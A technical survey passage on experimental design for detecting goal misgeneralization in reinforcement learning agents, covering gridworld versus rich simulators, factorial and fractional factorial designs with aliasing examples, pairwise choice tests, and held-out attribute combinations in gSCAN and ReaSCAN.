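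Ramanauskas and Şimşek concede that their simplified maze may not be diverse enough for agents to learn meaningful generalizations. They expect more complex agents that learn from images to show a preference between colour and shape, even if the maze agents did not.

A somewhat larger gridworld, such as a 13 by 13 grid with random walls, has far more layouts than an agent could memorise, so the mice in it have to learn to navigate, though they learn little else.

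Rich worlds also contain unplanned confounds, such as the inventory display that distracted some agents in the Procgen version of Keys and Chests. The gridworld version puts the inventory in its own channel, which makes that mistake much less likely. An experimenter who used only the gridworld would probably never have discovered the problem.

However, rich worlds make it harder to train a capable agent. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) reports that the best Craftax agent earned 18% of the maximum reward. When an agent that weak misses its target, there is little reason to attribute the failure to its goal. Craftax-Classic, a remake by Matthews and colleagues of the simpler game Crafter, is a better place to start. An agent trained there with PPO gets 90% of the maximum return after 51 minutes.

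### What the fast worlds let an experimenter set

A rich world is useful for these tests only if the experimenter can set its latent variables, the quantities in the simulator's state that determine the observation. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct control. It is a family of gridworlds with changeable rules, in which objects combine ten colours with seven types of tile. The experimenter can also choose the grid size, the number of rooms, the distractor objects, the step limit, the goal, and rules such as "a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns both into a red circle". The state stores goals and rules as short arrays of numbers, so the experimenter can change one by replacing its array.

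XLand-MiniGrid keeps some of the advantages of a small world. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the stored rules to compute the exact sequence of subgoals that solves each task. Training can reach nearly a million steps per second on one GPU, so 200 million steps can take under four minutes.

Its standard tasks need adapting, though, because they hide the goal and the agent has to discover it over repeated trials. An agent that approaches a red circle may only be finding out what red circles do. Keeping one goal throughout training would be safer for a test of learned preferences. Competence is a problem here too, since Nikulin and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply on types of goal held out of training, even on their simplest benchmark.

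Craftax exposes its whole state as a single object, so an experimenter can edit the map, the creatures and the inventory. The game also shuffles the effects of its coloured potions in every episode, so an agent can't rely on colour to know what a potion does. An experimenter could confound colour with effect by fixing the effects during training, then restore the shuffle for the test.

Nikulin and colleagues objected that Craftax has richer mechanics but offers less freedom to define tasks. Later work has added some of that freedom. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses MiniCraftax, an interface for changing the initial world and some of the mechanics. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) changes only the goal, replacing the built-in rewards with a reward of 1 for goals such as placing a furnace or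 having 64 pieces of wood.

MiniHack, which builds on the dungeon game NetHack, lets a designer specify part of a level. The game engine then randomly chooses any monsters, objects and traps the designer leaves open (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). This suits a factorial test well because the experimenter can fix the tested features and let everything else vary. Fast simulators are still appearing, such as *Factoriax* (2026), which runs on a GPU and is modeled on the factory-building game Factorio, but for these tests a simulator's speed matters less than which variables it lets the experimenter control.

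### Running the design in both worlds

A study can use both kinds of world, running the full design in the small one and repeating a few chosen cells in the rich one. A cell is one combination of settings, such as yellow cheese in the corner.

1. Choose factors that both worlds can express, and confound the same ones in training.
2. In the small world, test every cell with many agents, and score them against the best possible return.
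3. Pick the cells to repeat. Include the training combination, to check skill, and the cells in which the candidate goals conflict. Add any cell that revealed an interaction, and one in which the small world showed no effect, since a surprise there would be informative.
4. Write down the expected direction of each result before training anything in the rich world.
5. Train a smaller number of agents there, and compare directions before sizes.

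With 1,000 GPU hours, for example, one could train 900 gridworld agents at 40 minutes each, which takes 600 hours, and use the other 400 hours to train 13 Procgen agents. Thirteen agents are enough to notice that a strong preference has reversed, but too few to measure a weak preference.

Exact thresholds are unlikely to carry over, since they already differed between CoinRun and the mouse maze. They vary even among the gridworlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. With ordinary training, *Keys and Chests* also needed about 10% distinguishing levels, but *Cheese on a Dish* needed only about 1%. Still, more distinguishing levels reduced misgeneralization in every environment.

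If an effect appears in both a small gridworld and a rich generated world, it is unlikely to come from the way one of them draws its objects or lays out its mazes, but it could still have a cause that both experiments share. Langosco and colleagues, Ramanauskas and Şimşek, Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and Brown and Young all trained with PPO, so even perfect agreement among their results could reflect a property of that algorithm.

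Results already differ on whether colour or shape matters more to agents. Colour outweighed shape in the Procgen test with the yellow gem and the red line, whereas shape generally counted for more in Brown and Young's mazes. Object size in pixels may contribute to this difference but does not seem to fully explain it. Brown and Young's objects are 16 pixels wide, while each square of a 25 by 25 Procgen maze on a 64 by 64 image is less than 3 pixels wide, hardly enough to show a shape. But squares in the 5 by 5 maze are about 13 pixels wide, and most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

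Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that colour channels better explain their result. On a screen, yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem. Brown and Young's results also depend on the particular shape. In their fitted model, the strength with which a feature drives generalization is 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond. Whether colour or shape matters more therefore depends on which colours and shapes are compared.

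If a gridworld and a rich world give different results, the experimenter should first check whether the agents in the rich world can still do the task they trained on. If they can't, their choices are poor evidence about their goals. If they can, the experimenter can remove the differences between the worlds one at a time to see which one changes the result. For example, when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the background textures with plain black, the agents' responses to the red and green lines became much more alike.

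## Crossing features in full and fractional factorial designs

After choosing a world, the experimenter decides which combinations of features to put in it. A full factorial design uses every combination. A fractional factorial design uses a carefully chosen subset, which requires fewer tests but makes some explanations of the agent's behaviour impossible to tell apart.

Engineers have long used both full and fractional designs to improve industrial processes. *Hyper-Graeco-Latin square designs*, part of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains them with examples such as a polishing machine whose speed, feed and depth can each be set high or low. The same arithmetic applies when testing an agent, but some of the engineers' shortcuts are riskier because an agent's goal may be a combination of features.

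### Factors, settings and cells

The list of factors should come from the candidate goals. Any feature that went along with reward in training, and that could be part of what the agent pursues, is worth considering. Suppose the mouse trained in mazes that always had one yellow, wedge-shaped piece of cheese, somewhere in the 3 by 3 block of squares at the top left. Four features went together, which gives four factors:

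| Factor | +1 (as in training) | −1 (changed) |
|---|---|---|
| A, colour | yellow | white |
| B, shape | wedge | round |
| C, position | top-left block | bottom-right block |
| D, count | one piece | three identical pieces |

The number of cells is the product of the numbers of settings, so four factors with two settings each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cells. A third colour would raise this to 24. Five factors with two settings each need 32 cells, and seven need 128.

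For a factor like colour, either setting can be coded +1 and the other −1. But if +1 always means "as in training", the signs of the results are easy to read. A positive effect then means that the agent is more likely to approach when the feature matches training.

In each cell, the same agent runs through many mazes, and the experimenter records the share of episodes in which it reaches a piece of cheese. Everything outside the design, such as the layout of the walls, should vary in the same way in every cell. In NIST's polishing example, an experimenter who did all the shallow runs by day and all the deep ones at night could mistake an effect of temperature for an effect of depth. Similarly, if the mazes with round cheese were emptier, the experimenter could mistake an effect of the maze for an effect of the cheese's shape.

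The main effect of colour is the average result with yellow cheese minus the average with white cheese:

$$\text{effect of }A=\bar y_{A=+1}-\bar y_{A=-1}.$$

The interaction of colour and shape is calculated by the same subtraction, using the product $AB$ of the two codes in each cell. The result is half the difference between the effect of colour for wedges and its effect for round pieces, so it is zero if colour has the same effect for both.

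### A goal that needs two features at once

Suppose the mouse approaches with probability 0.9 when the cheese is both yellow and wedge-shaped, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Position and count make no difference, so the 16 cells fall into four groups of four:

| | Wedge | Round |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| White | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average is 0.5 for yellow cheese and 0.1 for white, so the main effect of colour is 0.4. Shape has the same main effect by symmetry. The product $AB$ is +1 for yellow wedges and white round pieces, which together average 0.5, and −1 for the other two groups, which together average 0.1. The interaction is also 0.4.

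An equation can hold all of this. Its constant is the average over all cells, (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. Each coefficient is half the corresponding effect, because going from −1 to +1 is a step of two units:

$$y=0.3+0.2A+0.2B+0.2AB.$$

For a yellow wedge this gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.9, and for a yellow round piece 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1. A full design with 16 cells can estimate 16 coefficients, and here the other 12 are zero.

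Someone who looked only at the main effects would conclude that the mouse likes yellow things and also likes wedges. In fact it ignores yellow things that aren't wedges. Three quite different mice have exactly the same main effects:

| What the mouse responds to | Yellow wedge | Yellow round | White wedge | White round | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features together | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | $0.3+0.2A+0.2B+0.2AB$ |
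| Each feature separately | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $0.5+0.2A+0.2B$ |
| Either feature | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | $0.7+0.2A+0.2B-0.2AB$ |

A positive interaction as large as the main effects indicates a conjunctive goal, which requires both features. An equally large negative interaction indicates that either feature is enough.

Smaller interactions need more care, because they depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose each matching feature adds 2 to a score that starts at 0, and the logistic function $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$ turns the score into a probability. The four groups then have probabilities of 0.98, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.5. The features' effects add up in the score, but the $AB$ coefficient for the probabilities is −0.07, because a probability of 0.88 can't rise much further. Converting the probabilities back to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, removes this interaction, but not the one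 in the conjunctive example, where all three coefficients are 1.1 on the log-odds scale.

### What half the cells can hide

To save half the cells, the experimenter can set the count by a rule, $D=ABC$, instead of varying it freely. That leaves eight cells:

| A | B | C | D = ABC | Approach | AB | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | 0.9 | + | + |
| + | + | − | − | 0.9 | + | + |
| + | − | + | − | 0.1 | − | − |
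| + | − | − | + | 0.1 | − | − |
| − | + | + | − | 0.1 | − | − |
| − | + | − | + | 0.1 | − | − |
| − | − | + | + | 0.1 | + | + |
| − | − | − | − | 0.1 | + | + |

Each factor still has four cells at each setting, and the estimated main effects of colour and shape are still 0.4. But the last two columns are identical, so the experimenter gets the same estimate for the interaction of colour and shape as for the interaction of position and count. With these eight cells, that estimate is the sum of the two interactions.

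The rule $D=ABC$ implies that $AB$ and $CD$ share a column. Any code multiplied by itself is 1, so multiplying both sides of the rule by $D$ gives $1=ABCD$, and multiplying that by $CD$ gives $CD=AB$. Effects that share a column are called aliases. *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs*, a textbook appendix, lists all the aliases for this fraction: $AB$ with $CD$, $AC$ with $BD$, $BC$ with $AD$, and each main effect with the interaction of the other three factors.

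Because only colour and shape have main effects, it would usually be sensible to guess that the interaction is between them. A mouse that ignored shape would get the same eight results only if it approached yellow cheese just when position and count both match training or both differ from it, which is an odd thing to learn. But sometimes there are no main effects to guide the guess. If training had rewarded yellow wedges and white round pieces but not the other two combinations, a successful mouse might follow $0.5+0.4AB$, which would give the same results in these eight cells as $0.5+0.4CD$.

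A conjunction of three features causes a more ordinary kind of trouble. Suppose the mouse wants a yellow wedge in the usual place and doesn't care about the count. Over all 16 cells, its behaviour is

$$y=0.2+0.1\,(A+B+C+AB+AC+BC+ABC).$$

In the half fraction, the column for $ABC$ is also the column for $D$, so count appears to have as large an effect as the other three features. A mouse that actually required a single piece would produce the same eight numbers, 0.9 in the training cell and 0.1 in the other seven.

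Engineers accept this risk because they expect interactions to be small compared with main effects, an assumption NIST calls "sparsity of effects". This is plausible for a polishing machine, whose yield changes smoothly with its settings, but a conjunctive goal violates it. If an agent's approach rate is 0.9 when $m$ features are all present and 0.1 otherwise, every main-effect and interaction coefficient for those features, up to the $m$-way interaction, equals $0.8/2^m$. The interactions an engineer would discard are therefore as large as the main effects, and they are needed to distinguish a goal of "yellow things and wedges" from one of "yellow wedges".

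Even in engineering, the assumption that interactions are negligible can fail badly. NIST illustrates half fractions with eight measurements on three factors. Four of the measurements give an effect of 8 for the first factor, close to the 8.5 from all eight. The same four give 16 for the second factor, but all eight give only 1.5. The difference of 14.5 is the interaction of the other two factors, which the half fraction adds to its estimate of the second factor's effect.

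### When a fraction is safe

A fraction's resolution describes how serious its aliases are. Each rule that defines the fraction can be written as a product equal to 1, as in $1=ABCD$. The resolution is the number of letters in the shortest such product, including products formed by multiplying rules together, and is customarily written as a Roman numeral.

- At resolution III, main effects have two-factor interactions as aliases.
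- At resolution IV, as in the example, main effects are clear of two-factor interactions, but two-factor interactions can be aliases of each other.
- At resolution V, main effects and two-factor interactions are all clear of each other, though two-factor interactions have three-factor ones as aliases.

The saving depends on the number of factors. These are the smallest suitable fractions in NIST's list:

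| Two-setting factors | All cells | Resolution IV or better | Resolution V or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 16 (no saving) |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 16 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 16 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 16 | 64 |

SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, recommends resolution V where resources allow. If that design is too large, the manual recommends resolution IV, followed by further runs if an ambiguous interaction appears. Identifying a goal sometimes requires higher resolution. If the goal might combine up to $m$ features, separating every effect of up to $m$ factors from every other requires a resolution of at least $2m+1$, which is V for pairs of features and VII for triples. In a five-factor resolution V design with $E=ABCD$, for instance, a goal defined by a conjunction of colour, shape and position would produce an apparent interaction between the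 other two factors.

Low-resolution designs are most tempting when there are many features to screen. A resolution III design can test seven factors in eight cells, but it aliases each main effect with three two-factor interactions. If the agent pursues a conjunction of two features, a third feature that it ignores will seem to matter just as much as they do. NIST's remedy is to run eight more cells with every sign reversed, which separates all the main effects from the two-factor interactions but doesn't separate those interactions from one another.

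A fraction is reasonably safe when any plausible goal is aliased only with implausible ones, such as goals that involve the background texture. The experimenter can arrange this by choosing which feature to assign to each factor in the design. In NIST's 32-cell design for eight factors, 13 of the 28 two-factor interactions are not aliased with any other two-factor interaction, and all 13 involve the first or second factor. Colour and shape are therefore best assigned to those two factors.

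Four more cells may resolve an ambiguous result from the eight-cell test of the mouse. NIST describes repeating the half of the fraction that has one factor at +1, with that factor changed to −1. Here, that means repeating the four single-piece cells with three pieces, for a total of 12 cells. If there are no three-factor interactions, the 12 cells separate all the main effects and two-factor interactions. For the mouse that wants yellow wedges, they give 0.2 for $AB$ and 0 for $CD$. They also distinguish this mouse from the one with the odd rule about position and count. The first mouse approaches three yellow wedges in the usual place 90% of the time, while the second would ignore them.

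### One object or a choice of two

So far each maze has contained one kind of cheese, and the test has measured how often the mouse gets it. This can show whether an object attracts the agent at all, provided there is a baseline for incidental contact, like the invisible coin in CoinRun. But an agent with nothing else to pursue may go to any object. If the rate is 0.9 in every cell, the features might be irrelevant, or the mouse might prefer yellow wedges but go to any object when there is no alternative.

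Putting two objects in the maze forces the agent to choose, so the result is a preference rate, the share of episodes in which it reaches one object before the other. This measure is more sensitive to mild preferences than testing each object alone, but it shows only relative preference. An agent can prefer a wedge to a round piece and still ignore both when it meets each one alone. Even an agent with no interest in either will bump into one of them first.

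Factorial arithmetic works for choices too, if each object has a score

$$s=\beta_A A+\beta_B B+\beta_{AB}AB$$

and the log-odds of choosing one object over another are the difference between their scores. With two colours and two shapes there are six possible pairs:

| Pair | Log-odds of choosing the first |
|---|---|
| Yellow wedge or yellow round | $2\beta_B+2\beta_{AB}$ |
| White wedge or white round | $2\beta_B-2\beta_{AB}$ |
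| Yellow wedge or white wedge | $2\beta_A+2\beta_{AB}$ |
| Yellow round or white round | $2\beta_A-2\beta_{AB}$ |
| Yellow wedge or white round | $2\beta_A+2\beta_B$ |
| Yellow round or white wedge | $2\beta_A-2\beta_B$ |

The last pair sets the training colour against the training shape, like the yellow gem and red line in Procgen. The interaction cancels out in this pair, although the pair seems the most informative. A mouse that wants only yellow wedges has equal coefficients for colour, shape and their interaction, so its log-odds for this pair are zero and it picks each object half the time. The experimenter might conclude that the mouse has no preference about colour or shape, although it strongly prefers one combination of them. The interaction affects only choices between objects that share a feature. This mouse would nearly always choose a yellow wedge over a yellow round piece,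 but would be indifferent between a white wedge and a white round piece.

### Brown and Young's 276 pairs

Brown and Young ran the largest test of this kind. They made 12 training objects by crossing three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), and trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of each agent further, one copy on each of the eight red or black objects. They left out blue at this stage as redundant, because red and blue each fill one colour channel of the image and are therefore equivalent to the network. The 12 single-stage agents and 12 × 8 = 96 two-stage agents make up the 108 in the main analysis.

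Each stage lasted 3 million steps in 8 by 8 mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and a penalty of 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. The 24 test objects also included a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. Each of the 100 episodes per pair ended after 200 steps if the agent had reached neither object.

Of the 276 pairs, 60 share a colour, 36 share a shape, and 180 share neither. The 60 come from 15 pairs of shapes in each of four colours, and the 36 from 6 pairs of colours in each of six shapes.

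| Kind of pair | Number | What it tests | For an agent trained on a red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same colour, different shape | 60 | Preference between shapes, repeated in four colours | 20 include a cross |
| Same shape, different colour | 36 | Preference between colours, repeated in six shapes | 18 include a red object |
| Different colour and shape | 180 | How colour and shape trade off | 15 set a red object against a cross of another colour |

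The pairs that share a feature can also show an interaction between colour and shape. If a red-cross agent strongly prefers crosses to rings when both are red, but not when both are blue, its preference for crosses depends on colour. Of the 180 pairs that share neither colour nor shape, 60 contain no red object and no cross, so they can show whether the agent has preferences about features it never pursued in training.

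#### Are the choices consistent?

An agent could prefer a ring to a plus, a plus to a circle, and a circle to a ring. To check for this, Brown and Young gave each of the 24 objects an Elo score, as in chess, where a player 400 points ahead wins about ten times in eleven. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and predicted the rest, then repeated this with a different quarter held out until they had predicted every pair once. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the agent more often chose the object with the higher score.

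This average covers nearly 300 agents, including 190 that trained with a distractor object in the maze. It excludes near-ties, where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. The 180 mixed pairs also have most of the weight. An accuracy of 93% on the 240 pairs that differ in shape and 68% on the 36 that share a shape would produce almost the same average, so it is worth computing accuracy separately for each kind of pair.

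An agent's choices can be consistent even if its preferences for colour and shape don't simply add up. For example, an agent that wants only red crosses is consistent, because it gives the red cross a very high score. Brown and Young's model comparison partly answers whether colour and shape add up. They measured the KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, where lower is better. Random guessing scored 0.3679. Giving every object its own score reduced this to 0.0921, and adding a value for each object's colour to a value for its shape reduced it to 0.1247. The additive model therefore achieves 88% of the improvement that comes from scoring every object separately.

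That suggests interactions were modest overall, but it doesn't rule out a conjunctive preference for the training object itself. Any one object appears in only 23 of the 276 pairs, so a special bonus for that object would have little effect on the average. A direct check is to take the scores of four objects and calculate

$$s(\text{red cross})-s(\text{red ring})-s(\text{blue cross})+s(\text{blue ring}),$$

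which is zero if colour and shape simply add up, and clearly positive if a red-cross agent wants the combination.

#### Shape, colour and earlier goals

Shape affected generalization more than colour on average, but not for every object. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly drawn to diamonds. In Brown and Young's fitted model, the average strength is 6.2 for the four training shapes and 3.6 for the three training colours. Black, which is also the colour of the walls, accounts for a good part of that gap. Without it, the colour average is 4.7.

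The model also makes it possible to work out what training on one object does to the value of others. Describe each object by a vector $\phi$ with a 1 for its colour and a 1 for its shape, and let $M$ be the fitted matrix of similarities between features. If all values start at zero, training on goal $g$ gives another object $x$ this share of the goal's own value:

$$\frac{\phi_x^{\top}M\,\phi_g}{\phi_g^{\top}M\,\phi_g}.$$

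For a red-cross agent, this is 63% for a blue cross and 25% for a red ring. For a red-diamond agent, it is 42% for a blue diamond and 47% for a red ring, so the order reverses, as it did in the experiment.

Goals from the first stage persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds, though neither had brought a reward in the second stage. To measure this across all the two-stage agents, Brown and Young compared agents trained on a feature only in the first stage with agents whose training was the same except that another feature replaced it. The first group valued the original feature much more.

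Earlier goals could also block new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red even more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of training therefore matters when two goals share a feature. An experimenter who starts from an already trained agent needs to include the features of its old goals in the test, because those goals also shaped the agent.

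Each agent in this study was trained with only one seed, so a surprising result for a single agent could be an accident of that run. Patterns across many agents are more reliable because each feature appears in many training histories.

### Impossible cells

Some combinations cannot exist. If "position as in training" had meant only the corner square, three pieces of cheese would not have fitted on it, and four of the 16 cells would have been impossible. The example therefore uses a block of squares. Redefining a factor so that every combination exists is usually the best solution.

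The experimenter can also merge the two factors that conflict. Position and count can become a single factor with three settings: one piece in the corner, one piece elsewhere, and three pieces elsewhere. Crossing this factor with two colours and two shapes gives a complete design of 12 cells. The experimenter can still estimate the interaction of colour and shape, and loses only the interaction of position and count, which no experiment could have measured.

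A count of zero cannot be crossed with colour or shape, because an absent object has neither. Empty mazes therefore belong in a separate control condition.

Comparing simple averages after dropping a cell is a mistake. Suppose the mouse wants yellow wedges, and the cell with three yellow wedges in the usual place is missing. The average is then 0.21 over the seven remaining cells with the cheese in the usual place, and 0.30 over the eight cells with it elsewhere. Position and count both seem to matter, though the mouse ignores them. Fitting the equation to the 15 cells by least squares avoids this error, provided the equation includes the interaction of colour and shape and omits at least the four-factor interaction.

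### Factors with many settings

Two settings are enough to compare a feature "as in training" with the same feature "changed", but the result can depend on which changed setting is used, as it did when Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced their red line with a green one. A test with only one alternative colour would not have shown this dependence.

Using every colour requires many cells when other factors also have many settings. For example, four factors with three settings each give 81 cells, and five give 243. The results are also harder to summarise, because the main effect of four colours takes three numbers to describe and their interaction with six shapes takes 15.

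These designs also have fractional versions. The smallest in NIST's handbook fits four three-setting factors into nine cells, but gives little information about interactions. Connor and Young's *Fractional Factorial Designs for Experiments With Factors at Two and Three Levels* catalogues 39 designs, for five to ten factors, that estimate all the main effects and two-factor interactions. These estimates assume that all higher interactions are negligible, so the results could still be misleading if three features interact.

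To avoid adding conditions, an experimenter can keep two settings but draw the changed colour at random from several in each episode. The main effect then compares the training colour with an average of the others, and the experimenter can check afterwards whether the agent responds differently to one of them. For an ordered factor such as distance or count, adding a middle setting is more useful. If an agent approaches one piece and three pieces equally often but avoids two, a test with only one and three pieces would find no effect of count.

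### Choosing cells on a short budget

Fractional designs were invented for experiments in which every run takes substantial resources, but testing a trained agent usually takes little compute. For the mouse, 16 cells with 100 episodes each take at most about 205,000 steps, or 0.1% of the 200 million training steps. Halving the number of cells would save almost no compute and would introduce all the aliases. If the factors vary only in the test, the full design is normally the right choice.

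When the factors belong to training rather than the test, every cell needs its own agents. An experimenter might, for example, vary the colours in the training levels to see how they affect the goal an agent learns. At 30 GPU hours per agent, 16 cells with five agents each would take 2,400 hours, so a half fraction would save 1,200. Large choice tests can also take a lot of compute. Brown and Young's 27,600 test episodes per agent could take 5.5 million steps, more than the 3 million in a training stage.

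When cells have to go, the candidate goals show which ones to keep. Write down what each goal predicts in each cell and look for differences:

| Candidate goal | Yellow wedge | Yellow round | White wedge | White round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow things | approach | approach | ignore | ignore |
| Wedges | approach | ignore | approach | ignore |
| Yellow wedges | approach | ignore | ignore | ignore |
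| Anything yellow or wedge-shaped | approach | approach | approach | ignore |

The two middle cells are enough to separate all four goals. The yellow wedge is still needed to check that the mouse can do its task, and the white round piece shows how often the mouse reaches cheese that none of these goals would lead it to. Since all four cells are useful, it is better to cross colour and shape completely, while position and count vary at random, than to spend the same effort testing a small fraction of the combinations of many factors.

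Applying the same reasoning to a single-stage agent in Brown and Young's mazes would leave 53 of the 276 pairs: the 20 same-colour pairs that include the training shape, the 18 same-shape pairs that include the training colour, and the 15 that set the training shape against the training colour. This would cut testing by about four fifths. But those 53 pairs would not show preferences among features the agent never pursued, so it makes sense to run all 276 on a few agents before dropping any.

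## Holding out attribute combinations in instruction-following tasks

An experimenter can also hold some combinations of attributes out of training and use them for the test. For example, an agent that has learned to fetch red circles and blue squares on request might be told to fetch a red square. Most of these tests use written instructions to tell the agent which object to reach in each episode. The agent therefore has to use both colour and shape during training, and only particular combinations of them are missing.

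### Eleven cells for training, one for the test

A well-known example is gSCAN, short for "grounded SCAN", which Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*. Its objects have four colours and three shapes. In one of its tests, the objects that the commands pointed to in training covered every combination except one:

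| | Circle | Square | Cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | training | *empty* | training |
| Green | training | training | training |
| Blue | training | training | training |
| Yellow | training | training | training |

Each gSCAN level is a 6-by-6 grid containing an agent and several objects, which come in four sizes. A command has a verb ("walk to", "push" or "pull"), a description of an object, and sometimes an adverb, as in "walk to the red square cautiously". The adverbs change the route or add movements. "Cautiously", for example, means looking both ways before each step. Objects of size 3 or 4 are heavy and take two pushes to move one space.

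In gSCAN, the network receives the level as numbers and writes out the whole sequence of actions, which counts as correct only if it matches the target sequence exactly. The network learns by imitating more than 300,000 demonstrations, without any reward. gSCAN therefore measures what a network can combine and provides only indirect evidence about the goals that reinforcement learning produces.

The table below gives the percentage correct on every gSCAN test for the original baseline and for a later network by Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), from *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*.

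| Test | Missing from training | Baseline, 2020 | Qiu and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing (random split) | 98 | 100 |
| B | Yellow squares described by colour and shape | 55 | 100 |
| C | Red squares as the target | 24 | 99 |
| D | Targets to the south-west of the agent | 0 | 0 |
| E | Circles of size 2 described as "small" | 35 | 99 |
| F | Pushing squares of size 3 | 93 | 100 |
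| G | "Cautiously", except for one example | 0 | 0 |
| H | "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 23 | 22 |
| I | Sequences of more than 15 actions | 2 | not tested |

Tests B and C differ in what they leave out of training. Yellow squares, used in test B, were the target 16,725 times in training, but always under descriptions such as "the square" or "the big square", so only the phrase "yellow square" was new. Red squares, used in test C, were never the target in training under any description. The baseline's score on yellow squares averaged 55 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 39 points, so a single network's score could be far from the average.

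In Test E, when a command names a size, a colour and a shape, the level contains two objects of that colour and shape in different sizes. A network that understood "red" and "circle" but guessed at "small" would score 50%. The baseline scored 53% on commands that named the colour, which suggests that it understood the colour and shape in these commands but was mostly guessing at the size.

Ruis and colleagues also tried creating extra training examples by swapping similar phrases, which raised the red-square score to 79%. But swapping "red circle" and "yellow square" can produce red squares as targets, which partly fills the empty cell. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the network itself got better at combining attributes.

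### Finding the object and producing the actions

Qiu and colleagues used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, in which the command and the grid can each influence how the network processes the other. Eighteen months after gSCAN appeared, this fairly standard network nearly solved five of the eight tests it was given. On the other three, the agent often got part of the task right. It finished at the correct position 98% and 88% of the time on the two adverb tests, G and H, so it had usually found the object but moved in the wrong manner. On Test D, it often reached the right row or the right column, but never both.

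Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, checked this by giving a similar network the target's location. It still scored 0% on D and G and 23% on H.

*Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning* (Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023) describes the difference as one between new combinations of inputs and new combinations of outputs. A red square is a new combination of familiar inputs, and the agent can reach it with familiar movements. Pulling while spinning requires a sequence of actions that never occurred in training. The paper's method generates related commands and solutions for the same level and gives them to the network as examples. It reached 80% on Test H, but only 3% on D and 0% on G.

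The input tests are the relevant ones for studying what an agent pursues, because an agent that walks to the correct object has chosen correctly even if it then pulls the object without spinning.

### When one attribute is enough

A high score on an empty cell can also be misleading. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) found in *ReaSCAN* that only 62.7% of gSCAN's yellow-square test levels required both colour and shape. Colour alone was enough in 25.2%, shape alone in 10.6%, and either one in 1.4%. A network that ignored shape could therefore identify the target in about 27% of the levels and guess correctly in some of the others.

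The cause was the choice of distractors, the other objects in the level. If the command names a yellow square and nothing else is yellow, the word "square" is redundant. ReaSCAN adds distractors that would be the right answer if one part of the command, such as the colour or the word order, were misread. Its commands are also longer and can, for example, refer to an object in the same row as another.

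On ReaSCAN's longest training commands, a baseline similar to the original gSCAN one scored 90% with random distractors and 53% with distractors chosen to compete with the target. Later networks did much better. The system in *NeSyCoCo* (Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2024) found the right object 97.5% of the time on average across ReaSCAN's seven tests, although it did not have to produce the actions.

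### A cell that was always wrong in training

In gSCAN's training levels, red squares appeared as distractors but never as the target. A network could therefore learn the rule "go to the object in the command, but never to a red square", which is always correct in training. In a reinforcement learning version, this rule would be a proxy goal that fails only when the target is a red square.

Sikarwar and colleagues found this problem in a simpler task, where the network only had to locate the object that a command described. They held out two combinations. Red circles never appeared in training, and green squares appeared only as distractors. Yet the network located red circles perfectly and struggled with green squares. When the researchers removed about 75% of the green-square distractors from training, accuracy on green squares rose to 100%, which showed that the network was able to combine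 "green" and "square".

The same thing seems to have happened in ReaSCAN, where red squares appeared as background objects in 266,164 training examples. Removing those examples improved a network's score on red squares, even though the training set shrank to less than half its original size.

This may also explain an odd result in gSCAN. When the command was "the red square", the baseline succeeded 8.5% of the time, below the 16.7% expected from picking an object at random. But it did not score below chance when the command described a red square in other ways, such as "the small square", so avoidance can't fully explain the result.

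An empty cell can also be an unfair test because the training data do not determine the right answer. One ReaSCAN test replaces "and" with "that is", which changes which object a clause describes. Sikarwar and colleagues point out that the two connectives had the same effect in every training command. Their network treated the second "that is" as "and" about 93% of the time, which is a reasonable interpretation of its training data. NeSyCoCo scored 95.9% on this test, compared with 27% for their network, but NeSyCoCo translates the commands with a large language model that had already learned English from other data.

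### What helps an agent combine attributes

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, used reinforcement learning, so their results are closer to the Procgen and maze experiments. Instead of a single cell, they held out a whole block:

| | First group of shapes | Second group of shapes |
|---|---|---|
| First group of colours | training | training |
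| Second group of colours | training | *test* |

Each level had two objects, and the wrong one matched the right one in either colour or shape, so the agent needed both words. Agents scored 91% on the missing block in a flat grid and 97% in a 3D room, but with five agents in each condition, the difference could be due to chance.

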